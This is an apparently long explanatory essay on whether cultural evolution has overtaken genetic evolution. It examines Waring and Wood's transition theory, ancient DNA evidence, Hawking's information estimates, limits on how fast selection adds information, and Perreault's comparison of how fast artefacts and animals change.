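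Some of what culture provides can only come from a group. A caesarean, for example, needs surgeons, anaesthetics, a hospital and the schools that trained the staff, which no one person could supply. Organised groups also tend to defeat or absorb less organised ones, even when the organised group's members are worse off. The first farmers had poorer health and nutrition than the hunter-gatherers before them, yet agricultural states spread over most of the world. Once survival depends mainly on culture, and culture belongs mainly to groups, the number of surviving children a person has will depend more and more on their group.

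### What would one have to measure?

Waring and Wood propose two quantities to track the change:

$$T_P = \frac{\eta_C^2}{\eta_C^2 + \eta_G^2} \qquad\qquad T_\omega = \frac{\sigma^2_{\omega,\,\text{group}}}{\sigma^2_{\omega,\,\text{total}}}$$

In the first, $\eta_C^2$ is the share of the differences between people that culture explains, and $\eta_G^2$ is the share that genes explain. If culture explains 60% of the variation in some trait and genes explain 20%, then $T_P$ is 0.75. The second divides the variation in fitness between groups by the total variation in fitness. It would be 0 if every country had the same average number of surviving children per person, and 1 if countries differed but everyone within a country had the same number.

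Both indices start near 0, when selection is only beginning to favour the ability to learn from others. They climb steeply in a middle stage, when genes and culture adapt to each other and particular genes go with particular customs. In the final stage both approach 1, and the correlation between genes and customs disappears because genes no longer have much to do with how people live. The biologist Stephen Stearns had suggested that the human transition might have stalled partway, but Waring and Wood interpret the weakening correlation as a sign of progress. The correlation alone isn't enough to tell which view is right, since it is low both before and after the transition.

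Waring and Wood estimate that humanity has recently entered the final stage and is still a long way from completing it. But they give no value for either index, and they concede that genes still play an "overwhelmingly large role" in shaping human traits. They also don't know what share of cultural adaptations belongs to groups, although the speed of the process depends on it. They ask for mathematical models, a system for measuring the indices regularly, and better estimates of how strongly group culture has selected genes. In the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, the team says that it is building such models and plans to collect data over the long term. Showing that the transition is accelerating, as Waring and Wood believe, would require measuring an index at least three times.

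A more basic problem with the indices is that they measure differences between people, whereas the theory is about dependence. If every woman who needs a caesarean can have one, access to the operation explains none of the differences between women, although some of them would have died without it. Likewise, if every country copied the same excellent health system, $T_\omega$ could fall towards zero even as everyone came to rely completely on that system. Both indices could therefore fall while a society completed the transition that Waring and Wood describe.

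Waring and Wood offer the worldwide fall in birth rates as perhaps the strongest evidence of pre-emption, but it fits all three evolutionary explanations they describe, so it is weak evidence for any one of them. Under pre-emption, cultural success takes over from genetic success, which would explain why richer and better-educated people tend to have fewer children. Alternatively, parents may do better by passing more wealth to fewer heirs, or people who spend more time among non-relatives may hear less that encourages them to have children.

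### Have genes stood still?

Ancient DNA shows a good deal of human genetic evolution, much of it probably caused by culture. Cultural evolution is faster, and Wood says that it "eats genetic evolution for breakfast", but this does not mean that genetic evolution has stopped. In 1864 Wallace came close to concluding that it had, at least for the body.

Milk is the best-understood case. Most mammals stop making lactase, the enzyme that digests the milk sugar lactose, after weaning. Some people carry a genetic variant that keeps lactase working in adulthood, a trait called lactase persistence. The variant would have been of little use to adults with no milk to drink. Once people kept dairy animals, those who could digest milk had a source of food that others lacked, and they left more descendants. As more people could drink milk, dairying became more worthwhile, so the custom and the variant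 could spread together.

Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, estimated how the strength of this selection changed over time. In Europe it was strong until about 100 generations (nearly 3,000 years) ago, then faded, and there is little sign of it today. Waring and Wood list lactase pills and dairy-free foods as examples of cultural pre-emption, and these do make the variant less necessary. But selection weakened thousands of years before lactase pills existed, so something else must have weakened it first.

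Milk is one of many cases. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, studied 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East, 10,016 of them with new data, and 6,438 modern people. They tested whether when a person lived helped predict which genetic variants that person carried, after accounting for how closely everyone in the sample was related. A consistent trend is a sign of directional selection, which makes a variant steadily more or less common. They found it at 479 places in the genome, each with a probability above 99%. Earlier scans had found 12 in 2015 and 21 in 2024. With a looser threshold, at which about half the signals are false, they project at least 3,800.

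Most of this selection was weak. If $p$ is the frequency of a variant, in their model $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ changes by the selection coefficient $s$ every two generations, or 58 years. The median strength was 0.86%. At that rate, a favoured variant would take 10,000 years to rise from 10% to about 33%. Some variants changed in frequency much faster, including one that greatly raises the risk of coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten. It rose from almost 0% to about 20% in the last 4,000 years, presumably because it protected people against some infection.

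The exact counts are less certain than the general finding. Colbran and colleagues found only 31 signals in 7,244 individuals from five regions of the world: 24 in Europe, four in East Asia, three in the Americas, and none in Africa or South Asia. They had less data outside Europe and used a stricter threshold. Even in Europe, their test would detect only about half of the variants with a coefficient of 2%, so it would miss most of what Akbari and colleagues report. Excluding one difficult region of immune genes, Akbari and colleagues could confirm only 18 of 38 sites that earlier studies had identified. Later studies may also fail to confirm some of the 479.

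They also found shifts in large combinations of variants, including those that today predict lower body fat, a lower risk of schizophrenia and higher scores on intelligence tests. These shifts are harder to interpret because the predictions are based on people in industrial societies, and there are no intelligence test scores from the Bronze Age to check them against. The variants linked to test scores also overlap heavily with those linked to diabetes risk, so selection may have acted on a different trait.

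The way people lived had changed. Selection on immune and metabolic traits was stronger in the Bronze Age than before farming, and Akbari and colleagues think new diets, larger populations and closer contact with animals are plausible reasons. If so, faster cultural change also sped up genetic evolution, at least for some traits. Farming produced more food from the same land, but it also created a problem of infectious disease. For thousands of years people had few cultural means of controlling disease, so they adapted to it genetically.

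The ancient DNA evidence counts against any general rule that a faster culture slows genetic evolution. It doesn't refute Waring and Wood, who expect genes and culture to adapt to each other in the middle stage. Their main examples of pre-emption come from modern medicine, and ancient DNA provides little evidence about the last century. Selection has also continued in industrial societies. In Iceland over the last hundred years, it has worked against the genetic variants that predict more schooling, the reverse of the older trend.

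Human genes have changed a great deal in 10,000 years, but directional selection (adaptation in a consistent direction) accounts for only about 2% of the change in variant frequencies that Akbari and colleagues measured. Migration, chance and other kinds of selection account for far more.

### Do societies have offspring?

The most serious objection to the theory is that societies rarely reproduce. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, draws on a distinction that the biologist Daniel McShea has applied to human societies. One kind of organism can replace another by having more offspring, growing faster or lasting longer. An aspen, for example, may win by growth alone as it spreads across a hillside. McShea argues that only reproduction in large numbers builds complex adaptations, because it tries out many variants at once. Societies occasionally found colonies,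 but mostly they endure or grow, as an empire does when it expands its territory.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny adds that selection works best in large populations, whereas a forager community competes with only a few others and seldom dies out or splits. Yet foragers adapted to new places fairly quickly. It is also unclear which groups would be competing. Camps of a few dozen people constantly exchange members and differ too little from their neighbours. Groups that share a language differ more, but they rarely act together.

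Waring and Wood have a good answer to the complaint about boundaries. They say group membership need not be permanent or exclusive, as long as the group affects who survives and reproduces. Groups can also mix genetically, because culture can keep them distinct. When the Kuba kingdom formed in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, previously separate peoples interbred more, but their shared state could still compete with its neighbours. One group can also outcompete another without anyone dying, because members of the losing group can join the winning one.

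None of this means that a society has offspring. When people join a successful group, the group grows but does not reproduce, and Sterelny remarks that "large trees are not thereby fitter for having more cells". Nejad Kourki accepts that human history may contain major transitions in a looser sense but thinks it contains no new individuals. The biologists Dinah Davison and Richard Michod propose that the new individuals are bundles of traditions, such as everything a band must know to hunt large animals, from making the tools to cutting up the meat. Nejad Kourki replies that a tradition is more like a trait than an organism. That seems right, though McShea admits that his judgement about societies is impressionistic, because nobody has compared societies' rates of growth and reproduction with those of organisms that went through a transition.

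Even if culture did replace genes as the main inheritance system, groups would not automatically become individuals. Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023), in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, note that a change in inheritance and the emergence of a new kind of individual often coincide, but not always. Waring and Wood's own best example of a change in inheritance is the switch from RNA to DNA early in the history of life, which they explain by DNA's greater stability and not by any new kind of individual. Waring and Wood reply that human culture is unusually bound up with groups, so the two changes come together in our case. This is persuasive for a national health service, but much less so for a recipe or a habit of washing one's hands, which anyone can take up alone and benefit from. The argument therefore depends on what share of culture works only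 through groups, which nobody has measured.

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, considers it highly improbable that people will live like ants, but thinks they could form a partnership with artificial intelligence that evolves as a unit. This avoids the problem with societies, because the unit would be a person and a device, and people have children who resemble them. The main condition is that children also inherit whatever in the partnership affects survival and reproduction, for example through a device that carries a copy of their parents' algorithms. Selection could then favour some partnerships over others. The way people use AI now doesn't meet this condition, since millions of unrelated people share the same few models and companies replace those models for everyone at once. McShea doubts that any such transition is likely soon,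 and Carmel and colleagues call the whole field "largely speculative". Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what more a human-AI partnership that evolved as a unit would need in order to think as one.

### The trouble with "stage"

The word "stage" wrongly suggests that each major transition replaces the one before and that life was bound to follow the sequence. When more complex organisms appear, the simpler ones usually carry on beside them, as *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* points out, and bacteria and similar cells still dominate the Earth. Szathmáry mentions a way complexity could rise, by any sensible measure, without any tendency towards it. Life cannot get simpler than some minimum, so if lineages wander at random between simpler and more complex forms, average complexity will drift upwards from that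 minimum.

Theories of human transitions easily turn into claims that history has a direction. Yohay Carmel, whose work Nejad Kourki discusses, identifies six steps from forager bands through cities and empires to a single global network, and predicts that societies will gain more and more control over their members. Victorian writers such as Herbert Spencer expected much the same. But the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow describe early cities in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine where people managed complicated social arrangements with much less control from above.

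Waring and Wood deny that anything in human evolution is inevitable, and Wood adds that evolution can produce "brutal outcomes" as well as good ones. Still, their model has three numbered stages ending in a "completed transition", and they place the present partway through. A more neutral description would be that people acquired a second inheritance system, culture, which now solves many problems that genetic adaptation once solved and creates new selection pressures on genes. That is a major transition in Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's original sense, a change in how life passes on information, and it doesn't require that human groups become a superorganism or that evolution has a destination.

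## Does recorded knowledge accumulate faster than genetic information?

If culture is a second inheritance system, we can ask how much information it contains and how quickly it is growing. In the 1970s, Carl Sagan proposed measuring both genetic and cultural inheritance in bits. Hawking (1996), in *Life in the Universe*, gave figures for both and drew a conclusion about evolution from them.

Human DNA contains about three billion nucleotides, the chemical letters of the genetic code. Each is one of four kinds and so carries up to two bits, for a total of six billion bits. Hawking thought that most of the sequence was redundant or inactive, and put the useful part at about 100 million bits. A paperback novel has about two million bits, so the useful part of a person's DNA holds as much information as about 50 novels. A national library with five million books holds ten trillion bits, or 100,000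 times as much as that useful part.

Hawking estimated that the useful information in our ancestors' DNA probably changed by a few million bits over the several million years they took to evolve from apes, or about one bit a year. By comparison, publishers released about 50,000 new books a year in English, containing about 100 billion bits. He admitted that most of this was "garbage", but thought useful information still accumulated millions or even billions of times faster in books than in DNA.

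He concluded that evolution had entered an "external transmission phase". Evolution had worked by natural selection for three and a half billion years, but for the last ten thousand years the growth had been in records outside the body. Some people would use the word "evolution" only for genes, but he thought this too narrow because people are more than their genes. He expected the phase to be short, since people would soon start to redesign their own DNA or build machines that could redesign themselves.

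Ancient DNA shows that Hawking was wrong to say human DNA had not detectably changed in ten thousand years. His multiplication is right, but he counted DNA and books differently. He divided the amount of information in DNA by sixty to leave out the useless part, but counted every book in the library in full.

His remark about garbage makes it possible to correct this. Books add raw information 100 billion times as fast as DNA. If counting only useful text reduces that advantage to between a million and a billion, then between one bit in 100,000 and one bit in 100 is useful. At the lower share, the library's ten trillion bits become 100 million, the same as the DNA. So the claim that the library is bigger depends on how much of it is worth keeping. The claim about speed is much more secure, because even at the lower share, books add a million useful bits a year, compared with one for DNA.

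### How much of a genome is useful?

Hawking's 100 million bits is a guess, and a biologist today would probably estimate the figure differently. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) starts with the part of the genome under purifying selection, where small changes usually do harm. A human genome takes up about 700 megabytes, and at least 7% of it is under purifying selection. That gives 49 megabytes, enough for the text of about 80 average books. This is roughly four times Hawking's figure and would reduce the library's advantage from a factor of 100,000 to about 25,000.

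Peck and Waxman call this method naïve and explain why it can fail badly. They use a standard model in which a population starts with a random genome and improves one mutation at a time until every possible single change would reduce fitness. If each letter of DNA affects fitness independently of the others, selection replaces about three quarters of the letters, because a random letter has a one in four chance of being the best. The final genome then contains a great deal of information about what works.

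If the effect of each letter instead depends on all the others, a population with a genome of five million letters gets stuck after about 17 improvements. Nearly the whole sequence is still random, but changing any letter would be harmful because it would disrupt the combination. Counting the letters under purifying selection gives ten million bits in both cases, even though selection produced almost none of them in the stuck population.

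Real genomes must lie somewhere between these extremes, and an error in the other direction is also possible. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) point out in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* that a bit of information can be spread over many places in the genome, each under selection too weak to detect. They simulated a trait affected by 1,000 such places in a population of 40. Selection stored less than a tenth of a bit at each place but 88 bits in all, enough to shift the trait far from anything chance would produce. Human height and many other traits also depend on large numbers of small genetic effects.

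So the useful content of a human genome could be well above or well below Hawking's figure. It can't exceed six billion bits, the capacity of the whole sequence. Even compared with that maximum, a library of ten trillion bits would be over 1,600 times larger if all its text were counted.

### How fast can selection add information?

Suppose half the deer in a herd carry variant A at one place in the genome, half carry variant B, and A is better. Finding out which variant a deer has takes one yes-or-no question. If all the B deer die before breeding, the answer is A for every remaining deer, and selection has added one bit.

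If the genome has another place with a good and a bad variant, mixed evenly among the deer, then removing the bad variant at both places in one generation leaves only one deer in four to breed. Removing it at ten places leaves only one in 1,024. In this simple case, a population in which a fraction $f$ survives to breed gains at most $\log_2(1/f)$ bits.

The number of offspring limits how much selection a species can sustain. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of parents with 16 offspring. If the population is to stay the same size, on average only two of the 16, or one in eight, can go on to breed, which amounts to three bits of selection. The essay puts mammals at roughly one bit per generation. That bit is shared among all the variants under selection in the entire gene pool, however many animals it contains.

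The geneticist Motoo Kimura had found a similar limit earlier, in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He measured the information in a genome by how unlikely it was to arise by chance, and showed that it grows in proportion to the fitness a population loses while a better variant replaces a worse one. His preferred value for this loss was 0.199, which gives about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that higher animals had gained about 100 million bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period. Hawking's figure for the useful information in human DNA is also 100 million bits.

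In 1995 Robert Worden derived another strict limit, usually a small fraction of a bit per generation, and argued that it held for sexual species too. The physicist David MacKay disagreed. He found that a population gains at most about one bit per generation through mutation alone, but can gain about $\sqrt{G}$ bits with recombination, where $G$ is the size of the genome in bits.

To see how recombination could make such a difference, suppose that a genome has 10,000 places, each filled at random with a good or a bad variant. A typical individual has about 5,000 good variants, give or take 50. If only the better half of the population breeds, the parents average about 5,040, and so do their offspring. The average has risen by 40 good variants, with the same loss of life that settled a single question among the deer. This is possible because an individual that fails to breed usually has slightly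 more bad variants than average across its whole genome, so its failure to breed makes each of them slightly rarer in the population.

Recombination allows the population to do this again by combining good variants from different parents. Some offspring then do better than either parent, which gives selection new differences to work on. Without recombination, the descendants of the best individual would take over, carrying its thousands of bad variants, and further progress would have to wait for new mutations.

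Worden replied that MacKay's model was unrealistic because it assumes each good variant adds the same benefit whatever else is in the genome. The criticism is fair, and Peck and Waxman's stuck population shows how much the assumption can matter, but it doesn't restore a universal limit of one bit.

Hledík and colleagues have a more general result. They ask how differently evolution would turn out with and without selection if one could run it many times under the same conditions. If $\varphi(u)$ is the probability of outcome $u$ without selection and $\psi(u)$ its probability with selection, the information that selection has added is

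$$D = \sum_u \psi(u)\log_2\frac{\psi(u)}{\varphi(u)}$$

For two variants that would be equally common by chance, $D$ is one bit if selection makes the better one certain, and 0.53 bits if it raises its probability to 90%. Hledík and colleagues proved that the gain in one generation is limited by

$$\Delta D \le k\,N\,C$$

where $N$ is the population size and $C$ the cost of selection, a measure of how unequal the individuals' chances of having offspring are. $C$ is 0 if they all have the same chances, and 1 if half have none and the other half share the breeding equally. $k$ is 1 in asexual species and 2 in sexual ones where selection acts on both parents.

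The factor $N$ makes this limit far looser than the old ones, but populations only get near it when selection on each variant is weak. If a new mutation has one carrier in a population of 100 and only that carrier can breed, the mutation is certain to take over. The cost is 6.6 and the gain is 6.6 bits, so selection adds only one bit per unit of cost. Most of the cost goes into making the mutation spread at once, although the gain depends only on whether it eventually spreads. Weak selection just improves the odds that it will, and can add up to $N$ bits per unit of cost.

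Hledík and colleagues give a limit of 600 bits per generation for a population of 10,000 with a cost of 0.03, but they think it unlikely that our ancestors kept up that rate. Some selection must have been strong and therefore wasteful, and changing conditions would have reversed some of the gains.

Hawking's rate of one bit a year is about 25 bits per human generation. This exceeds the deer and Kimura figures but is well within what Hledík and colleagues allow, so it is possible, though Hawking gave no reason for it. The exact rate hardly matters to his argument. The table compares each rate with his 100 billion bits of new English text a year, and with the one million bits that remain if only one in 100,000 is useful.

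| Genetic rate | Bits per generation | Bits per year | All new text is faster by | Useful text is faster by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimura | 0.29 | 0.012 | 9 trillion | 90 million |
| Half the population breeds, simplest case | 1 | 0.04 | 2.5 trillion | 25 million |
| Hawking | 25 | 1 | 100 billion | 1 million |
| Example from Hledík and colleagues | 600 | 24 | 4 billion | 40,000 |

Recorded knowledge accumulates much faster than genetic information even if Hawking underestimated the genetic rate by a factor of 24. If he overestimated it, the gap is even larger than he said.

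### All the DNA on Earth

Hawking compared books with the DNA of one species, but the comparison looks very different for the whole living world. Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015) multiplied the number of cells in each major group of organisms by the group's average genome size in *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*. Bacteria and other cells without a nucleus number about $5 \times 10^{30}$ and have about 3.2 million base pairs each. (A base pair is one letter of DNA with its partner on the opposite strand.) Plants have far fewer cells but much larger genomes, and account for about two thirds of the total DNA. Animals contribute less than 1%.

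The total is $5.3 \times 10^{37}$ base pairs, which would weigh about 50 billion tonnes. The margin of error is wide, at $\pm 3.6 \times 10^{37}$, but rough checks based on DNA in soil and water and on the Earth's organic carbon gave similar magnitudes.

In *Information in the Biosphere*, Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016) compare the information in DNA with digital storage. Four base pairs fit into one byte, so all the DNA on Earth comes to about $1.3 \times 10^{37}$ bytes. They estimate that the world's digital information was five zettabytes ($5 \times 10^{21}$ bytes) in 2014 and was growing by 30–38% a year. They calculate that at this rate it would match the DNA total in about 110 years.

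The time to catch up is the logarithm of the gap divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor:

$$t = \frac{\ln\left(1.325\times10^{37} \,/\, 5\times10^{21}\right)}{\ln(1+r)}$$

With growth $r$ of 38% this gives 110 years, and with 30% it gives 135. Gillings and colleagues also say that digital information has doubled about every two and a half years, which would give 128 years. Their headline figure of 110 years is therefore the shortest time consistent with their numbers, and the crossing falls anywhere from 2124 to 2149.

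Starting the calculation from today's storage changes the result little. If the world stores 100 zettabytes in 2026, the same growth rates put the crossing between 2127 and 2150. If it stores only ten, the crossing comes seven to nine years later, because a tenfold error is small compared with the gap. The growth rate matters far more. At 15% a year from 2014, the crossing would take about 250 years.

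Such growth also seems unlikely to last. A one-terabyte memory card weighs perhaps a quarter of a gram, so storing $1.3 \times 10^{37}$ bytes would take about three billion billion tonnes of cards, around a twentieth of the Moon's mass. DNA stores the same amount in 50 billion tonnes. The extrapolation therefore holds only if people invent storage vastly denser than any memory card. Gillings and colleagues acknowledge that the expansion can't continue without more energy or a major technological innovation.

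One could also compare how fast information is transmitted. Lingam, Frank and Balbi (2023), in *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere*, estimated that bacteria and similar cells send one another about $10^{24}$ bits a second in chemical signals. They assumed that each cell can signal to six neighbours, signals 0.4% of the time, and sends one bit about every 10,000 seconds while signalling. All human conversation transmits about $3 \times 10^{11}$ bits a second. Internet traffic in 2022 was higher than that, but still about a billion times lower than the cellular rate. If it kept growing by 26% a year, it would overtake the cellular rate around 2113.

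Lingam and colleagues find it intriguing that this date is so close to the one for storage. The closeness shouldn't add much confidence, because both calculations start with an enormous gap and close it by assuming that growth of around 30% a year will last for about a century. Their estimate also doesn't measure accumulation, since bacterial signals and video calls can both vanish without adding to what the next generation inherits.

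### Comparing like with like

The planetary totals mostly count copies. Every living cell of an oak contains essentially the same genome, and Landenmark and colleagues count it once per cell. They argue that even identical organisms interact differently with their surroundings, and that a species needs a minimum number of individuals to survive. These are good reasons to count copies when measuring how much a biosphere can do, but not when measuring how much distinct information evolution has produced. The figure for digital storage has the same problem, because it counts a film stored on a million phones a million times.

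Suppose we count each genome once and there are ten million species, each with 100 million useful bits that no other species has. This is surely an overestimate, since related species share most of their genes. The total is $10^{15}$ bits, whereas the world's digital storage in 2014 was already $4 \times 10^{22}$ bits. Even if only one stored bit in a million was original, digital information had passed the genetic total by then. The crossing therefore lies in the past or in the next century, depending on whether copies count, so we can learn little about knowledge from its date.

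Hawking also compared a library, the work of a whole civilisation, with the DNA of only one person. On the generous assumption above, the ten million species together contain as much information as a hundred such libraries. A fairer match for one genome might be what one person can learn. Somebody who read a novel a day for 60 years would take in about 44 billion bits, over 400 times Hawking's figure for DNA, but would remember only a small part of it.

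Storage is a poor measure of knowledge. Five zettabytes is four billion times the size of Hawking's national library, but people in 2014 did not know four billion times as much as a national library contains. Security footage of an empty car park can fill gigabytes and add almost no knowledge. Knowledge can even grow while the number of bits falls, when a short theory replaces a long list. Kepler's laws of planetary motion take up a few lines, and astronomers can use them to calculate positions that would otherwise fill volumes of tables.

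Peck and Waxman discuss a more suitable measure. If there are $\Omega$ possible types of organism and $Q$ of them are at least as fit as a given organism, that organism scores $\log_2(\Omega/Q)$ bits. The single best of 1,024 possible beak shapes would score ten bits. A random sequence that happened to be preserved scores little, however long it is. In principle, one could rate a bridge design or a recipe the same way, by asking what share of the alternatives would work at least as well. This seems hopeless for a library, because someone would have to judge every book that could have been written instead.

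A subtler flaw in Hawking's comparison of rates is that his figure for genes counts only what selection kept, while his figure for books counts what publishers printed. New books are more like new mutations. At half a mutation per billion DNA letters per year, a child of 25-year-old parents has nearly 80 new mutations. About 130 million children are born each year, so together they have about ten billion new mutations. At two bits each, that is 20 billion bits a year, a fifth of Hawking's figure for new English books.

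So books were ahead of genes by only five to one in new, untested information, compared with 100 billion to one in Hawking's comparison. Most of the difference comes from what happens to new information after it appears. Chance removes most new mutations, and selection can remove a harmful one only when its carriers have fewer children. But writers and readers can revise on purpose and learn from strangers, advantages that Hawking's bits measure only indirectly.

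Hawking's claim about speed is the best supported of his conclusions. His library is larger than one genome, but the comparison is lopsided, and we can't tell from the planetary totals which inheritance is richer. The claim about speed holds if even a small part of what people write is worth keeping. At 24 bits a year, the highest genetic rate in the table, genes could keep up only if the 50,000 English books published in a year contained no more than three letters of useful text. MacKay's formula allows a higher rate for 100 million useful bits, about 10,000 bits per generation, or 400 a year. Even then, the books could contain only about 50 letters of useful text, less than an ordinary sentence.

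## Do tools and customs change faster than bodies?

Counting bits measures how quickly records pile up, but not how quickly people change what they make and do. In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, Perreault (2012) mentions that Japanese swordsmiths followed essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years, whereas Darwin's finches, a group of birds on the Galápagos Islands, change shape from one year to the next. Most researchers nevertheless assumed that culture changes faster, but Perreault noticed that nobody had tested this systematically.

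Comparing a sword with a beak takes a unit that works for both. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed one in 1949 and named it after Darwin. A trait changes at one darwin if it grows or shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.72) in a million years. If its average is $x_1$ at the start and $x_2$ at the end, and $\Delta t$ is the time between them in millions of years, the rate is

$$r = \frac{\ln x_2 - \ln x_1}{\Delta t}$$

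The ten toolmakers' blades lengthened from 11 cm to 12.4 cm in one generation of apprentices. If that took 20 years, the rate is

$$r = \frac{\ln(12.4/11)}{0.00002} \approx 6{,}000 \text{ darwins}$$

If the blades kept changing at this rate for a million years, which nobody expects, they would be longer by a factor of $e^{6{,}000}$. The unit depends only on ratios, so it can be used to compare changes in a house with changes in a snail, but it ignores how much a trait varies within a population. Biologists also use the haldane, which measures change in standard deviations per generation. Perreault couldn't use it because archaeologists often don't report standard deviations and nobody is sure how long a cultural generation lasts.

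### Why short intervals look fast

Suppose 12.4 cm is the best length for a blade, and later makers keep to it. Someone who compares blades made 1,000 years apart will find the same 1.4 cm difference but calculate a rate of 120 darwins. This is a fiftieth of the earlier figure, though both are correct.

In *Causes and Consequences of Apparent Timescaling Across All Estimated Evolutionary Rates*, Harmon, Pennell and colleagues (2021) found that the highest rates of evolution come from the shortest intervals, whether biologists study DNA, bodies or the formation of new species. They doubt that this is because evolution keeps accelerating. Acceleration could produce the pattern, since short intervals are easiest to observe in the recent past, but short intervals in the fossil record also give high rates, however long ago they fell.

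Much of the pattern comes from how rates are calculated. De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, point out that we should expect a downward slope when we divide change by time and plot the result against time. If the amount of change is unrelated to the interval, the rate over an interval ten times longer is a tenth as high. If a trait wanders at random, the rate over the longer interval falls to about a third. The rate stays the same only if the trait keeps changing steadily in one direction, which few traits do for long. Hansen reports in *Three modes of evolution?* (2024) that changes in fossils are as large over a hundred years as over a hundred thousand. De Lisle and Svensson even found the downward slope in changes within a single generation, mostly in long-lived fish, when the population had no time to evolve.

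Artefacts show the same effect. On Perreault's fitted line, a rate measured over ten years is about 16 times higher than one measured over 1,000 years. Archaeologists usually compare ancient objects across long gaps, because so little survives, but can often compare recent ones across a few years or decades. Recent culture would therefore seem to change faster even if the pace had always been the same. Measured rates for artefacts about 10,000 years old are around a third of those for artefacts about 100 years old, and Perreault thinks the difference in intervals explains at least part of this. However, he tested age and interval in separate models, so some of the difference could be real acceleration.

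### Arrowheads and animals

Perreault collected 573 rates of change in artefacts from the archaeological literature and compared them with 503 rates for animals, living and fossil. The artefacts, most of them North American, include arrowheads, cooking pots, longhouses, clay pipes and window glass. He used only measurements of a single dimension, such as the width of an arrowhead or the thickness of a pot.

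The artefacts changed at an average rate of 4,709 darwins and the animals at 3,187, but the two sets of rates overlapped enormously. Rates for artefacts ranged from 7 darwins to 614,969, the highest being for the length of iron and steel projectile points in Saskatchewan. Rates for animals ranged from 0.003 to 298,103. These averages also mix long and short intervals. Perreault therefore used a mixed model, a regression that fits one line relating rate to interval for artefacts and another for animals, and allows for the tendency of measurements from the same series to be similar. Comparing the two lines at the same interval avoids the arithmetical problem, because both changes are then divided by the same length of time.

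A rate of $r$ darwins over $t$ million years multiplies the original measurement by $e^{rt}$. At 349 darwins over 1,000 years, that is $e^{0.349} = 1.42$, a change of 42%. The table gives the typical rates from Perreault's model.

| Interval | Artefacts, in darwins | Animals, in darwins | Change in artefacts | Change in animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a month | 76,104 | 76,104 | 1% | 1% |
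| One year | 21,989 | 14,707 | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 years | 349 | 61 | 42% | 6% |

Over a year the difference would be hard to see. A blade 12 cm long would grow by about 2.7 mm and a bone of the same length by 1.8 mm. After 1,000 years the blade would be 17 cm long and the bone less than 13 cm. (Either could equally well have shrunk, since Perreault ignored the direction of change.)

The gap widens because, according to the fitted lines, the logarithm of the change grows roughly as $\Delta t^{0.4}$ for artefacts but $\Delta t^{0.2}$ for animals. Over an interval 1,000 times longer, this logarithm is about 16 times as large for artefacts but only about four times as large for animals. Selection often keeps a body close to a form that works, while people may more often change what they want from a tool. But the slopes alone can't establish this explanation, because De Lisle and Svensson show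 that very different processes can produce the same slope.

Perreault suggests another reason for the difference. Animals can grow differently without any genetic change, for example when food is scarce. If some of the rapid changes in living animals are of this kind, they inflate the biological rates over short intervals but do not accumulate over longer ones.

Perreault reran the model without the fossils, using only the 283 animal rates from living populations, and reports that the difference between artefacts and animals increased. This is true over long intervals. By his coefficients, artefacts change nearly eight times as fast as animals over 1,000 years, but only about 12% faster over a single year. The 2012 evidence that culture changes faster is therefore strong over centuries but weak over single years.

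The sample could be biased in either direction. Archaeologists probably miss some of the fastest cultural changes, because a sudden new style can look like the arrival of a new people. Perreault tried to avoid this confusion by using only populations that stayed in one place, which may have excluded real cases of rapid change. But archaeologists recorded some of the series, including those for window glass and pipe stems, to help date sites. An object that never changes is useless for dating, so quick-changing artefacts may be overrepresented.

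Perreault also calculated the change per generation, using 20 years for humans. By this measure, artefacts changed faster than animal bodies at every interval, even those shorter than a human generation. His coefficients imply a gap of roughly 35-fold over one year. The figure is approximate because the margin of error he prints for one coefficient is inconsistent with its significance level. Most of the gap comes from the conversion to generations. If an animal breeds once a year, the conversion multiplies the human advantage by 20, so artefacts that change 1.5 times as fast per year change 30 times as fast per generation.

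### Pop songs and moths

In 2020 Lambert, the evolutionary biologist Armand Leroi and their colleagues came to a conclusion that seems to contradict Perreault's. They studied four kinds of modern culture, which Scientific American's *Pop Culture's Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution* lists:

- 17,094 songs from the American singles chart between 1960 and 2010
- 2,210 car models on sale in the United States from 1950 to 2010
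- 2,203 novels from the United States, Ireland and England, dating from 1840 to 1890
- 170,577 clinical articles from the *British Medical Journal* between 1960 and 2008

They followed many traits of each through time. For cars, they used obvious traits such as engine power and the distance between the axles. For novels and medical articles, they used topics such as grief or the English aristocracy. Songs are harder to measure, but *The evolution of popular music* (Mauch, MacCallum and colleagues, 2015) had already used computers to analyse the harmony and timbre (quality of sound) of about 17,000 chart recordings. Researchers can use such data to follow the share of songs with loud guitars, much as a biologist follows average beak depth in finches.

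The cultural traits changed about as fast as the traits of well-studied animals, among them Darwin's finches, the scarlet tiger moth and a snail. Biologists chose these animals hoping to watch them evolve within a few decades, and Lambert and colleagues regard their rates as close to the upper limit for evolution in nature, so a similar rate in culture isn't slow. They suggest that Perreault found a larger difference between cultural and biological rates partly because he didn't concentrate on such fast animals.

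Leroi thinks culture changes at a modest pace because people like some novelty but not too much. When the charts have had little guitar rock for a while, it sounds fresh again, so musicians record more until listeners tire of it. Music changes plenty from year to year, but over 50 years much of that change cancels out. "The songs may change, but the music stays the same," Leroi told Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020). Changes in finches' beaks cancel out in a similar way, as the beaks grow in one drought and shrink after the next rains.

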